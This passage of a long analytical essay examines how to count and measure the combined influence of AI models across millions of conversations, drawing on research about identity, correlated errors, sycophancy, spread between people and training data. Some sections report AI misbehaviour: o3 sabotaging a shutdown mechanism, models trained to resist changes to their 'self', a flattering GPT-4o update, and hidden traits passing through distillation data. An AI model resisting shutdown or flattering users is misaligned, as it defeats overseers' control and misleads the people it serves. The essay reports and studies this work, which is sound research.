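| No added training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
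| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

A fairly small set of dialogues raised how often a model answered yes to "Is that copy you?" from almost never to more than four times in five. A developer could therefore make a model claim to be one agent or a million without changing how many people it reaches.

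The training also made the models more likely to reject a change that would end whatever they had learned to call "I". The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for models that identified with their goal to 52 for those that identified with the running instance. When asked to configure a successor, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% for models without this training.

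The replacement results are the most relevant to counting agents. Models that identified with their weights usually accepted being shut down if an identical copy took over, much like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. They usually refused if the replacement was unrelated. If deployed models behaved this way, there would be a better case for adding up each model's conversations as the actions of one agent.

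However, the models only chose between options in made-up scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version just once. Some of the increased approval of copying also didn't depend on what the models identified with. Even models that identified with a single running instance approved copying more often than untrained ones, and all the trained versions became more willing to copy an unrelated model.

### Replies as policies

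Another argument for adding up the conversations does not depend on minds or goals. The same policy runs in every conversation, so if a thousand people send the same message in the same context, the model draws all thousand replies from the same distribution. Any tendency to answer one person in a certain way therefore applies to the others too.

Askell and colleagues use this reasoning in the Constitution, where they describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". Their example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should usually answer. Claude should be more cautious about a request for detailed instructions on making such gases, because a different mix of people would send it. Thinking about policies can also help when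 someone splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces, because checking each reply separately could miss the larger task.

The Constitution says that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also gives this scale as a reason for strict honesty, since a lie that seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

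Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares generalized similar reasoning in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under their theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Suppose two exact copies of a program must separately decide whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends defecting, so both copies end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because the copies will make the same choice.

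If a million borrowers sent identical messages, a model that followed causal decision theory would weigh an expected 0.1 changed decisions in each conversation, while one that followed functional decision theory would weigh 100,000. But a theory of how to choose doesn't determine what caused the mortgages. If a researcher rewrites one reply by hand, the other 999,999 stay the same, as with Ay and Polani's two copies of a coin toss, whereas all million can change if the developer retrains the model.

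Both figures are correct because they describe different interventions. The larger one measures the policy's influence. The developer can use that influence deliberately by changing the policy, but a single conversation cannot. We can therefore add up effects over everyone the policy serves without first showing that the policy is an agent. Real borrowers word their questions differently, so they may not all get the same advice even under a shared policy.

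### Authors, guidelines and franchises

People already add up influence in some similar human cases. We credit the author of a popular personal finance book with its effect on all its readers, although each reads it alone. The author made one set of choices, much as a developer chooses one set of weights. But the author knows what the book recommends, and every reader gets the same text. A developer has not read the model's replies in advance, and the model writes a new one for each person.

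A clinical guideline is closer to a policy, since it links symptoms to treatments for patients its writers will never meet. Changing it may change treatment in thousands of medical practices. But a doctor who applies the guideline has separate training and can overrule it, whereas a conversation has no judgement independent of the model's weights. Doctors can also read the guideline and criticise it line by line, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

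Several products built on one model resemble a franchise, in which the restaurants share recipes and a name but each owner hires staff and keeps most of the profit. The comparison fits the bank and the developer's app quite well, because the two businesses have separate interests and can give the model different instructions. It is a poor fit for individual conversations, which don't have separate profits that could conflict.

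### Signs that conversations act together

Evidence that conversations share a goal would strengthen the case for counting them as one agent. The easiest evidence to find is communication, such as a shared memory or messages between instances. The Constitution describes an instance of Claude that directs others as subagents. The subagents treat it as their operator or user, while it treats what they send back as information, not instructions. Such a group has a common task and a chain of command, so there is more reason to count it as one agent than to count a million separate chats about mortgages as one.

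Another sign would be a willingness to lose in one conversation so that another succeeds. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Telling models that the machine held their only copy increased resistance among those that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues read this as evidence that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the added sentence also makes the shutdown sound more dramatic.

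A more direct test would tell the model how its other conversations had gone. Researchers could ask it for mortgage advice many times, changing only how many earlier borrowers they said had chosen a fixed rate, and make clear that this number did not affect prices. An adviser concerned only with the present borrower should ignore the number. If the model pushed a fixed rate until the total reached some level and then stopped, its conversations would be working towards a common result. The conversations could still be separate advisers that reason alike if the advice was the same at every level.

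## Whether separate conversations push the same way

Advisers who never communicate can still have a large combined effect if they all lean the same way. If they lean different ways, much of their gross influence cancels out. The amount that cancels depends on the correlation between conversations.

Suppose the model in the mortgage example recommends a fixed rate in half its conversations and a variable rate in the rest. Each recommendation raises or lowers the average reader's chance of taking a fixed rate by 0.1, and the effect on the number of fixed-rate mortgages is the sum of a million such pushes. If there are N pushes, each with standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ, then

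variance of the sum = N σ² [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

The square root of this variance is the typical size of the total effect. With σ = 0.1, it is 100 mortgages if the pushes are independent, about 10,000 if ρ = 0.01, and 100,000 if every reader hears the same thing. Nobody would notice an effect of 100, because the readers' own choices typically make the total vary by about 490.

The effective number of conversations is how many independent ones would average out equally well:

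effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

For a million conversations and ρ = 0.01, it is about 100. Adding users barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

A slight bias is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose training leaves the model recommending a fixed rate in either 55% or 45% of conversations, and nobody knows which before release. The recommendations in any two conversations then have a correlation of exactly 0.01. A tester who read a few dozen replies would probably miss the bias, yet it adds or removes 10,000 fixed-rate mortgages. Once someone has measured the bias, it is an average effect in a known direction.

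### Outcomes with a threshold

Cancelling matters most when the result depends on passing a threshold, as in an election. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum and each has a 49.5% chance of voting yes. The expected yes vote is 495,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so the proposal almost certainly fails.

In a vote of one million people, a proposal that needs a majority is expected to get 495,000 yes votes without the model's influence. If the model raises everyone's chance of voting yes by one percentage point, the expected yes vote rises to 505,000 and the proposal almost certainly passes. If the model instead raises the chance for a random half of voters and lowers it by the same amount for the rest, the expected yes vote stays at 495,000 and the proposal almost certainly fails. The model changes about 10,000 votes in both cases. If it pushes everyone the same way but the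 direction was an accident of training, the proposal's chance of passing rises from near zero to about one half.

Whether the model changed the result depends on the margin as well as the number of changed votes. A proposal with 40% support, for example, would fail whichever way the model pushed voters.

### One message for everyone, or a different one for each

A sender who wants a particular result may do better by telling different people different things. Economists study this with a model called Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender knows something the receivers do not and commits in advance to a rule for what to tell them. The receivers know the rule and revise their beliefs accordingly. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, analysed a sender who privately advises many people on whether to adopt a product.

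Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the solution for a product that is either good or bad. The sender recommends a good product to everyone. The sender can also recommend a bad one to person i, but only with a probability of at most

aᵢ = min { [γ / (1 − γ)] × [gain from adopting a good product / loss from adopting a bad one], 1 }

Here γ is the probability that the product is good. If the sender recommended bad products more often than this, the person would do better to ignore the recommendation. The sender can't raise these limits and can only choose which people hear a recommendation at the same time.

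If the sender of a bad product can recommend it to each of two people at most half the time, it could send a shared message recommending it to both half the time, or separate messages that always recommend it to exactly one of them. Either way, one person adopts on average. A sender who needs both people to adopt succeeds half the time with the shared message and never with separate ones. If one adopter is enough, the sender still succeeds half the time with the shared message, but always succeeds with separate ones.

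Arieli and Babichenko prove a general version of the case for shared messages. If each adopter is worth more when others adopt too, as with a messaging app, the sender should correlate the recommendations as much as possible. If each additional adopter is worth less than the last, the sender should spread the recommendations out. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) shows that in that case even independent messages achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

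Votes are more complicated. Suppose a bad proposal needs 500,000 of a million votes, people vote yes only if the sender recommends it, and each person's limit is 0.4. The sender has at least three options:

- Giving everyone the same message succeeds 40% of the time.
- Deciding independently for each voter produces about 400,000 yes votes, so it almost always fails.
- Recommending the proposal to a random 500,000 voters on 80% of occasions, and to nobody otherwise, succeeds 80% of the time. Each voter still hears a recommendation with probability 0.4.

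In the most effective plan, people hear different messages, and someone must coordinate who hears what. Separate conversations with a chatbot could not achieve this coordination without a shared memory or a common instruction.

People can also compare what they hear. In an example from *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026), a supplier needs two of three managers to buy a product. The supplier always succeeds with separate messages, and succeeds three-quarters of the time with one message for all three. If one manager can see what the supplier tells the other two, the supplier succeeds at most five-sixths of the time. It would likewise be harder to tell borrowers different things if they showed each other their replies.

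Chatbot users rarely know the rule that determines the replies, so they may follow bad recommendations more often than the theory's limits allow. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting when a shared message benefits its sender than for predicting how many people it would persuade.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several assistants may not cancel out their biases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate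 models, even when they came from different companies.

Random guessing is a weak comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation has a similar problem. Twenty firms hiring for the same job each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest. With independent random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and twenty human recruiters might have rejected them too.

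*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on forecasts of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

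The contrast is less striking than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, so two forecasters' errors on a question both include the same outcome. If half the answers are yes and each forecaster picks 30% or 70% at random, their errors have a correlation of about 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The human range also comes from earlier research on other questions. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same questions and calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Spiro's finding that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, is better evidence of a common push.

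Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus later moved towards those the models would have given. They also moved towards the truth, and after Spiro allowed for this, the models had no detectable effect. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the later forecasts could have been made as little as two months after the launch. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

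Across five subject areas, the forecasters' average errors before ChatGPT already correlated at 0.87 with the models' errors. Five data points are very few, but the result is consistent with models having learned these biases from people.

### Answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also produce the same ideas when there is no right answer, which multiple-choice tests don't show. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

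Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither paper measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Those may be similar too, since people also often compare time to a river.

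Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, though many rarer comparisons also appeared. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tested. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users and operators can reduce the repetition without waiting for developers to retrain the models.

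### Whether users become more alike

Similar replies affect the total only if people adopt them. The best evidence that they do comes from studies of writing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers found stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but the stories were also more like one another. No single writer could have noticed this similarity. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, and that their topics differed systematically.

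In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. However, participants chose how much to use it, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

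Their second experiment avoids this problem. Three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The models' revisions all moved the essays in a common direction, even when the instruction was only to correct the grammar, while the students' own revisions were smaller and went in many directions. One student had concluded that the country was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently. The measure of these shifts combines style with content, so it doesn't show how far the models moved the essays' opinions.

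Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews for a major AI conference, about a fifth of which were written largely by language models. Scores in those reviews were a point higher on average. If every reviewer had used a model, the higher scores might not have changed which papers ranked highest. Since only some did, a borderline paper could get in just because it happened to get a model-written review.

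Most of this research covers short periods. *Technohybridism* (2026), which lists many of the main studies, notes that they usually involve single sessions or limited samples. The studies show that AI assistance makes people's work more alike while they use it, but not whether they would also write more alike without it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to a widely used model can reach all its conversations almost at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

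The update pushed every conversation towards agreement, but agreement leads different people to different conclusions. Whether a borrower leaned towards a fixed or a variable rate, the model's reply would say that the choice was wise. The effects on the number of fixed-rate mortgages could therefore have largely cancelled out.

On other outcomes, the same replies could push everyone in one direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, one conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. If both sides of a quarrel consulted such a model, they would disagree more about who was right, but both would become less likely to apologise. Whether separate conversations push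 the same way therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

### Evidence that models push people apart

Personalisation could strengthen this effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people and tested whether models became more agreeable when given this history. A short profile of the user raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not significantly change it for GPT 5.1. Political explanations moved closer to a user's views only when the model could infer those views. The study did not test whether users' opinions changed.

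Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured opinions with 3,285 participants and four political topics. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the study's standard models had no effect on attitudes, while models instructed to flatter or disagree sometimes did.

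Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the strongest evidence that ordinary chatbots don't drive people apart. They gave 1,510 Americans decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's initial leaning in 62% of its arguments, yet users with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the groups to move apart.

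A likely reason is that a few opposing arguments told people something new, while the supporting arguments mostly repeated what they already thought. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more flattering, the two groups no longer moved closer together, but they did not move significantly further apart than people without a chatbot. So sycophancy does push people apart, but in ordinary models the information in the replies seems to outweigh it. Results from three minutes spent on an unfamiliar decision may not hold for months of conversation about politics or a marriage, where users have firmer views and the model knows more about them.

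### Measuring the common push and the gap

People can become more alike without moving in any common direction. Conlon and Schwardmann's method makes it possible to separate the two, because it records each person's leaning before the conversation. They estimate

choice = α + β₀ · LeanUp + β₁ · T · LeanUp + β₂ · T · LeanDown + ε

LeanUp and LeanDown are 1 for people with that leaning and 0 for everyone else. T is 1 for people who talk to the model, and ε here is the error term, not the compliance rate. β₁ is the model's effect on people who lean up, and β₂ is its effect on people who lean down. β₁ − β₂ is the change in the gap between the groups. If the groups are the same size, the average of β₁ and β₂ is the common push.

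In the mortgage example, suppose half the readers lean towards a fixed rate and half towards a variable rate. Without advice, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second take a fixed rate. As before, one reader in five does what the model recommends.

| What the model recommends | Leaning fixed: share taking fixed | Leaning variable: share taking fixed | All readers | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
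| No advice | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| Fixed, to everyone | 76% | 44% | 60% | 32 points |
| Fixed or variable, at random | 66% | 34% | 50% | 32 points |
| What the reader leans towards | 76% | 24% | 50% | 52 points |

A researcher needs both measures, because the gap alone cannot distinguish a model that recommends a fixed rate to everyone from one that answers at random, and the total alone would miss the effect of the agreeable model. Conlon and Schwardmann also had to consider randomness, since it too could have narrowed the gap between their groups. They rejected it partly because the chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

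In their data, β₁ was −0.113 and β₂ was 0.103, so the average is close to zero. This doesn't rule out shared pushes, because "up" meant something different in each task. A push towards generosity in one task and towards caution in another could cancel in the pooled figure. Researchers would need to calculate the average separately for each question.

They would also need more than one version of the model, because all users of a single version are exposed to the same lean. Adding users makes the estimate of that lean more precise but doesn't show how much leans vary between versions. A developer could train twenty versions and randomly assign 10,000 consenting users to each. By chance alone, the share of users taking a fixed rate would typically vary by half a percentage point between versions. Leans like the one that produced a correlation of 0.01 would move that share up or down by a percentage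 point, which would be detectable across twenty groups.

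## Influence that travels on through software, other models and other people

A borrower who never opens the app can still end up with the mortgage the model recommends. A neighbour may repeat the advice, a broker's software may act on it before anyone reads it, and another model may receive it in a message or be trained on it. These routes differ greatly in how much of the original effect they pass on, and anyone who counts influence through all of them can easily count the same mortgage twice.

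### Software that acts on an output

Businesses mostly use models through an API, so a program receives the output first. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude classify a million API exchanges and a million app conversations from November 2025. An exchange counted as automation if someone handed over a task with little back-and-forth, or gave feedback only when needed. Three-quarters of the API exchanges were automation, compared with 45% of the app conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index* had put the API share at 77% in September 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Learning curves* that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026, though API users were still far more likely to hand over a task in a single instruction.

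These figures don't show how much goes unchecked. A request to translate a paragraph counts as automated even if the person who sent it reads every word. But checking is getting harder. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session producing one contained a single human prompt. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic uses its own models unusually heavily, so most companies are probably some way behind.

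A fixed program that copies the model's answer passes on nearly all of the model's influence. Suppose a broker's software queries the model about 10,000 mortgages and files whichever application the model recommends. The compliance rate is then 1, compared with 0.2 for human readers. If the model always recommends a fixed-rate mortgage, and half of these borrowers would have chosen one anyway, the software changes 5,000 decisions. It would take 50,000 human readers to produce the same number of changes. The data-processing inequality allows for this, since a program that copies exactly loses no information.

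The contrast is greater in a long chain. If four programs in a row each reverse one answer in a hundred, about 92% of the original effect remains (0.98⁴). If the advice instead passes through four people who each follow what they hear one time in five, 0.16% remains (0.2⁴).

Software can also block influence. A program that accepts only "fixed" or "variable" discards the rest of the model's reply, including any argument in it. Spot checks remove influence only from the cases reviewed. If an employee reviews one application in ten and corrects every recommendation they disagree with, nine-tenths of the effect remains.

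### Models that run where their developers can't see them

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't even count the calls to the model, as a company selling access through an API can, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies that run Chinese models this way. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

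According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The company runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Alibaba's sales figures would therefore not include this use.

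Counting downloads would not help much either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. One download may serve nobody or an entire industry. The committee wants to restrict Chinese models, so its warnings are partly advocacy, but the usage figures come from the companies.

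Even a complete count of exchanges would measure only deployment breadth, not how much of the assistant's behaviour came from Airbnb's own changes. The baseline also depends on the period considered. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The realistic alternative to that model is a system that doesn't work properly over a few weeks, but a rival model over a few years, and the rival might give much the same answers.

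### Whose convention a group of models adopts

When models read one another's outputs, a group of them can settle on a common answer that nobody chose. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which agents repeatedly propose names for the same thing and remember what they hear. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, examined groups of copies of one model. The copies agreed on a name even when none of them favoured any name at the start, and chance decided which name won.

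In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 agents, with eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent had a memory of 20 names, which the researchers first filled with a meaningless string assigned to its model, such as "fmhja". At each step, a randomly chosen speaker read its own memory and chose one of three names. A randomly chosen listener then added that name to its memory and dropped the oldest. Trials lasted up to 1,440 steps.

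The researchers ran 108 trials in each of seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In every family, the strongest model's name won most often. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the largest model supplied a third of the agents, but its name won 78% of the trials, so counting agents would have understated its influence.

In games with two names and 12 agents of each model, the stronger model won between 67% and 83% of trials, depending on the model family. Claude Opus 5 won 39 of 48 trials against the smaller Haiku 4.5, about 15 more than the 24 expected if the two models were equally influential.

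Minegishi and colleagues think larger models win because they more consistently choose the most common name in their memory. By their estimates, if one of two names fills 60% of an agent's memory, the smallest Gemma model outputs that name 72% of the time and the largest 77%. Over hundreds of exchanges, this small difference can move the whole group towards the larger model's name. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the models won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, fairly close to an even split.

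The game leaves out most of what happens when agents work together. No choice is right or wrong, the agents give no reasons, and any agent can talk to any other. The result is most relevant to things like file formats and naming rules, where a group needs a convention and many would work. It provides little evidence about whether a strong model could persuade weaker ones to abandon a correct answer.

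### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also affect another by supplying the other's training data. In distillation, developers train a "student" model, often a smaller or cheaper one, to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student can be expected to pick up the skills and opinions in those outputs. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that it can also pick up traits that the outputs never mention.

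In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any lists that contained anything else, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12% before the training. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers was one that gave harmful advice. A model trained on those numbers did the same in almost 10% of replies to unrelated questions, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

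van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, obtained the effect with politicians as well as animals. When the teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen 2.5 named him in about 78% of answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without such instructions, named him in 0.06%. In a test with pandas, a simple classifier could barely tell the two kinds of number list apart, so inspecting the data might not have revealed the trait.

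The effect is far from universal. A third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost none, and chess moves carried traits less well than numbers did. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists meant to favour them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results can't rule this out. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it's hard to know whether the objection applies to Cloud and colleagues' main results.

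Cloud and colleagues generally found no hidden transfer when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so this route matters mainly within one family of models. Ordinary imitation also works between families. The House committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their capabilities. A reply from an American product built on a Chinese model could therefore be partly shaped by another American model without that model's developer knowing.

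### People who repeat what they hear

The best example of how to measure spread between people is an experiment Facebook ran during the 2010 US congressional elections, described in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). On election day, about 60 million adult users saw a reminder to vote, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched several million users to public voting records.

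Bond and colleagues measured the direct effect by comparing users who saw the message with users who did not, and the indirect effect by comparing the friends of these two groups. They estimated that the message produced 60,000 additional votes directly, or about one for every thousand people who saw it, and another 280,000 through friends. Nearly all of the spread was between close friends, who probably also knew each other offline. The version without pictures had no detectable effect on turnout.

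An experiment that measured only the users themselves would have missed about four-fifths of the votes. The indirect figure is less certain than the direct one because it sums a tiny effect over a huge number of friendships. However, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found that voting increased among both the people who saw the message and their close friends.

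The ratio of indirect to direct votes may not apply to chatbots. Facebook showed people pictures of friends who had voted, and those pictures seem to have made the message work. A chatbot's reply is private unless the reader mentions it.

### AI wording in documents and speech

Words are easier to trace than advice because researchers can search for them in millions of texts. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues examined more than 15 million abstracts. They used each word's frequency in earlier years to project how often it should appear, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. In 2024, "delves" appeared more than twenty times as often as expected. They concluded that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

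People also use language models to write outside science. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 models had written or altered about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints and up to 24% in company press releases.

These shares show that people use models to write, not that they have adopted the wording. Speech is better evidence of adoption. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed academic talks and podcasts in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written by a model, so Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) used unscripted podcast conversations in *Model Misalignment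 and Language Change*. They also found that words associated with AI became more common, while their synonyms showed no consistent change.

A speaker might have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot helped write, or from a colleague. Word counts include all three routes but can't separate them, and some of the words might have become more popular even without chatbots. Borrowing a word, like clicking a different link, takes no effort and carries no risk, so it is a poor guide to how far advice about mortgages would spread.

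### How far the spread goes

If the model directly affects D recipients, and each affected recipient affects r others on average, those others affect r more each, and so on:

total = D + Dr + Dr² + … = D / (1 − r), when r is below 1

If r is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. In the mortgage example D is 100,000, which gives the following totals.

| Others affected by each recipient (r) | Total after three further rounds | Eventual total |
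|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 124,800 | 125,000 |
| 0.5 | 187,500 | 200,000 |
| 0.9 | 343,900 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 400,000 | No finite limit |

When r is near 1, a small error in it can greatly change the estimated total. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the eventual total. A short study can also miss most of the spread. With r = 0.9, only about a third of the total has appeared after three further rounds.

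In practice, r falls as the advice reaches people who have already heard it, so even a message that starts with r above 1 eventually runs out of new recipients. r is also an average, and readers can differ greatly. If 99 readers tell nobody and one is a journalist whose article changes 50 decisions, r is 0.5, but the total in any one case depends heavily on whether a journalist is among the readers.

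People can pass on a message that did not change their own decision. Most people who clicked "I Voted" on Facebook would have voted anyway, but their friends could still see their pictures. Likewise, a borrower who always wanted a fixed rate may repeat the model's argument to a neighbour. It is therefore wrong to calculate r for the Facebook message by dividing 280,000 by 60,000. That calculation assumes that only people whose own vote changed could affect others, and its result, about 4.7, would imply unlimited growth. An investigator who uses the formula should count everyone who passes the message on, and work out separately how many of the people it reaches change their decision.

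### Counting each outcome once

Adding up the decisions changed at each link in a chain can count the same decision twice. Suppose 100,000 readers change their mortgage after asking the model, and the advice also persuades 50,000 of their friends. If 20,000 of these friends are already among the 100,000 readers, the links add up to 150,000, but only 130,000 mortgages differ from the baseline.

The same problem arises between companies. For example, an American model's outputs might help train a Chinese model, which Airbnb then customises, and a guest might book a different flat because of the customised model's reply. All three companies could truthfully say that the booking would have been different without them. If each reports it, the booking is counted three times.

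Researchers can avoid this by choosing a final outcome, such as the mortgage or the booking, and measuring how it differs from the baseline across everyone the influence could reach. Estimates for the separate links help explain how the effect came about, but they don't belong in the total.

Measuring the final outcome requires a comparison group that the influence hasn't reached through other people. About 98% of the users in the Facebook experiment saw the message with pictures, so nearly all the friends of the comparison group had seen it. A better design for measuring total effects would randomly assign whole towns, instead of individual users, to one of two versions of a model and compare all new mortgages, including those of people who had never used the model. Some advice would still cross town boundaries, which would make the difference look too small. The study would also need many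 towns, because people in the same town share lenders and house prices.

### Maps of which products depend on which models

A map of the connections between models, data and products would show investigators where to look. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani et al., 2023) recorded 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, and 356 dependencies between them. The House committees recommended an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product, which could supply similar information for commercial software.

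Such a map could show that five apparently independent mortgage services use the same model. It could also show which companies might be reporting the same outcome, and which products a change to one model would affect.

A line on a dependency map shows only that a dependency exists, not how many outputs pass along it, how often a person checks them or how much the recipient's behaviour would change with a different model. The line can look the same whether a company uses the model to draft one internal memo a month or to answer every customer. Public maps also miss private adaptations and undisclosed training data, where outsiders most need help. Companies could fill some of these gaps by recording the volume of automated decisions and testing what happens when they substitute another model, although they may regard the records and test results as trade secrets.
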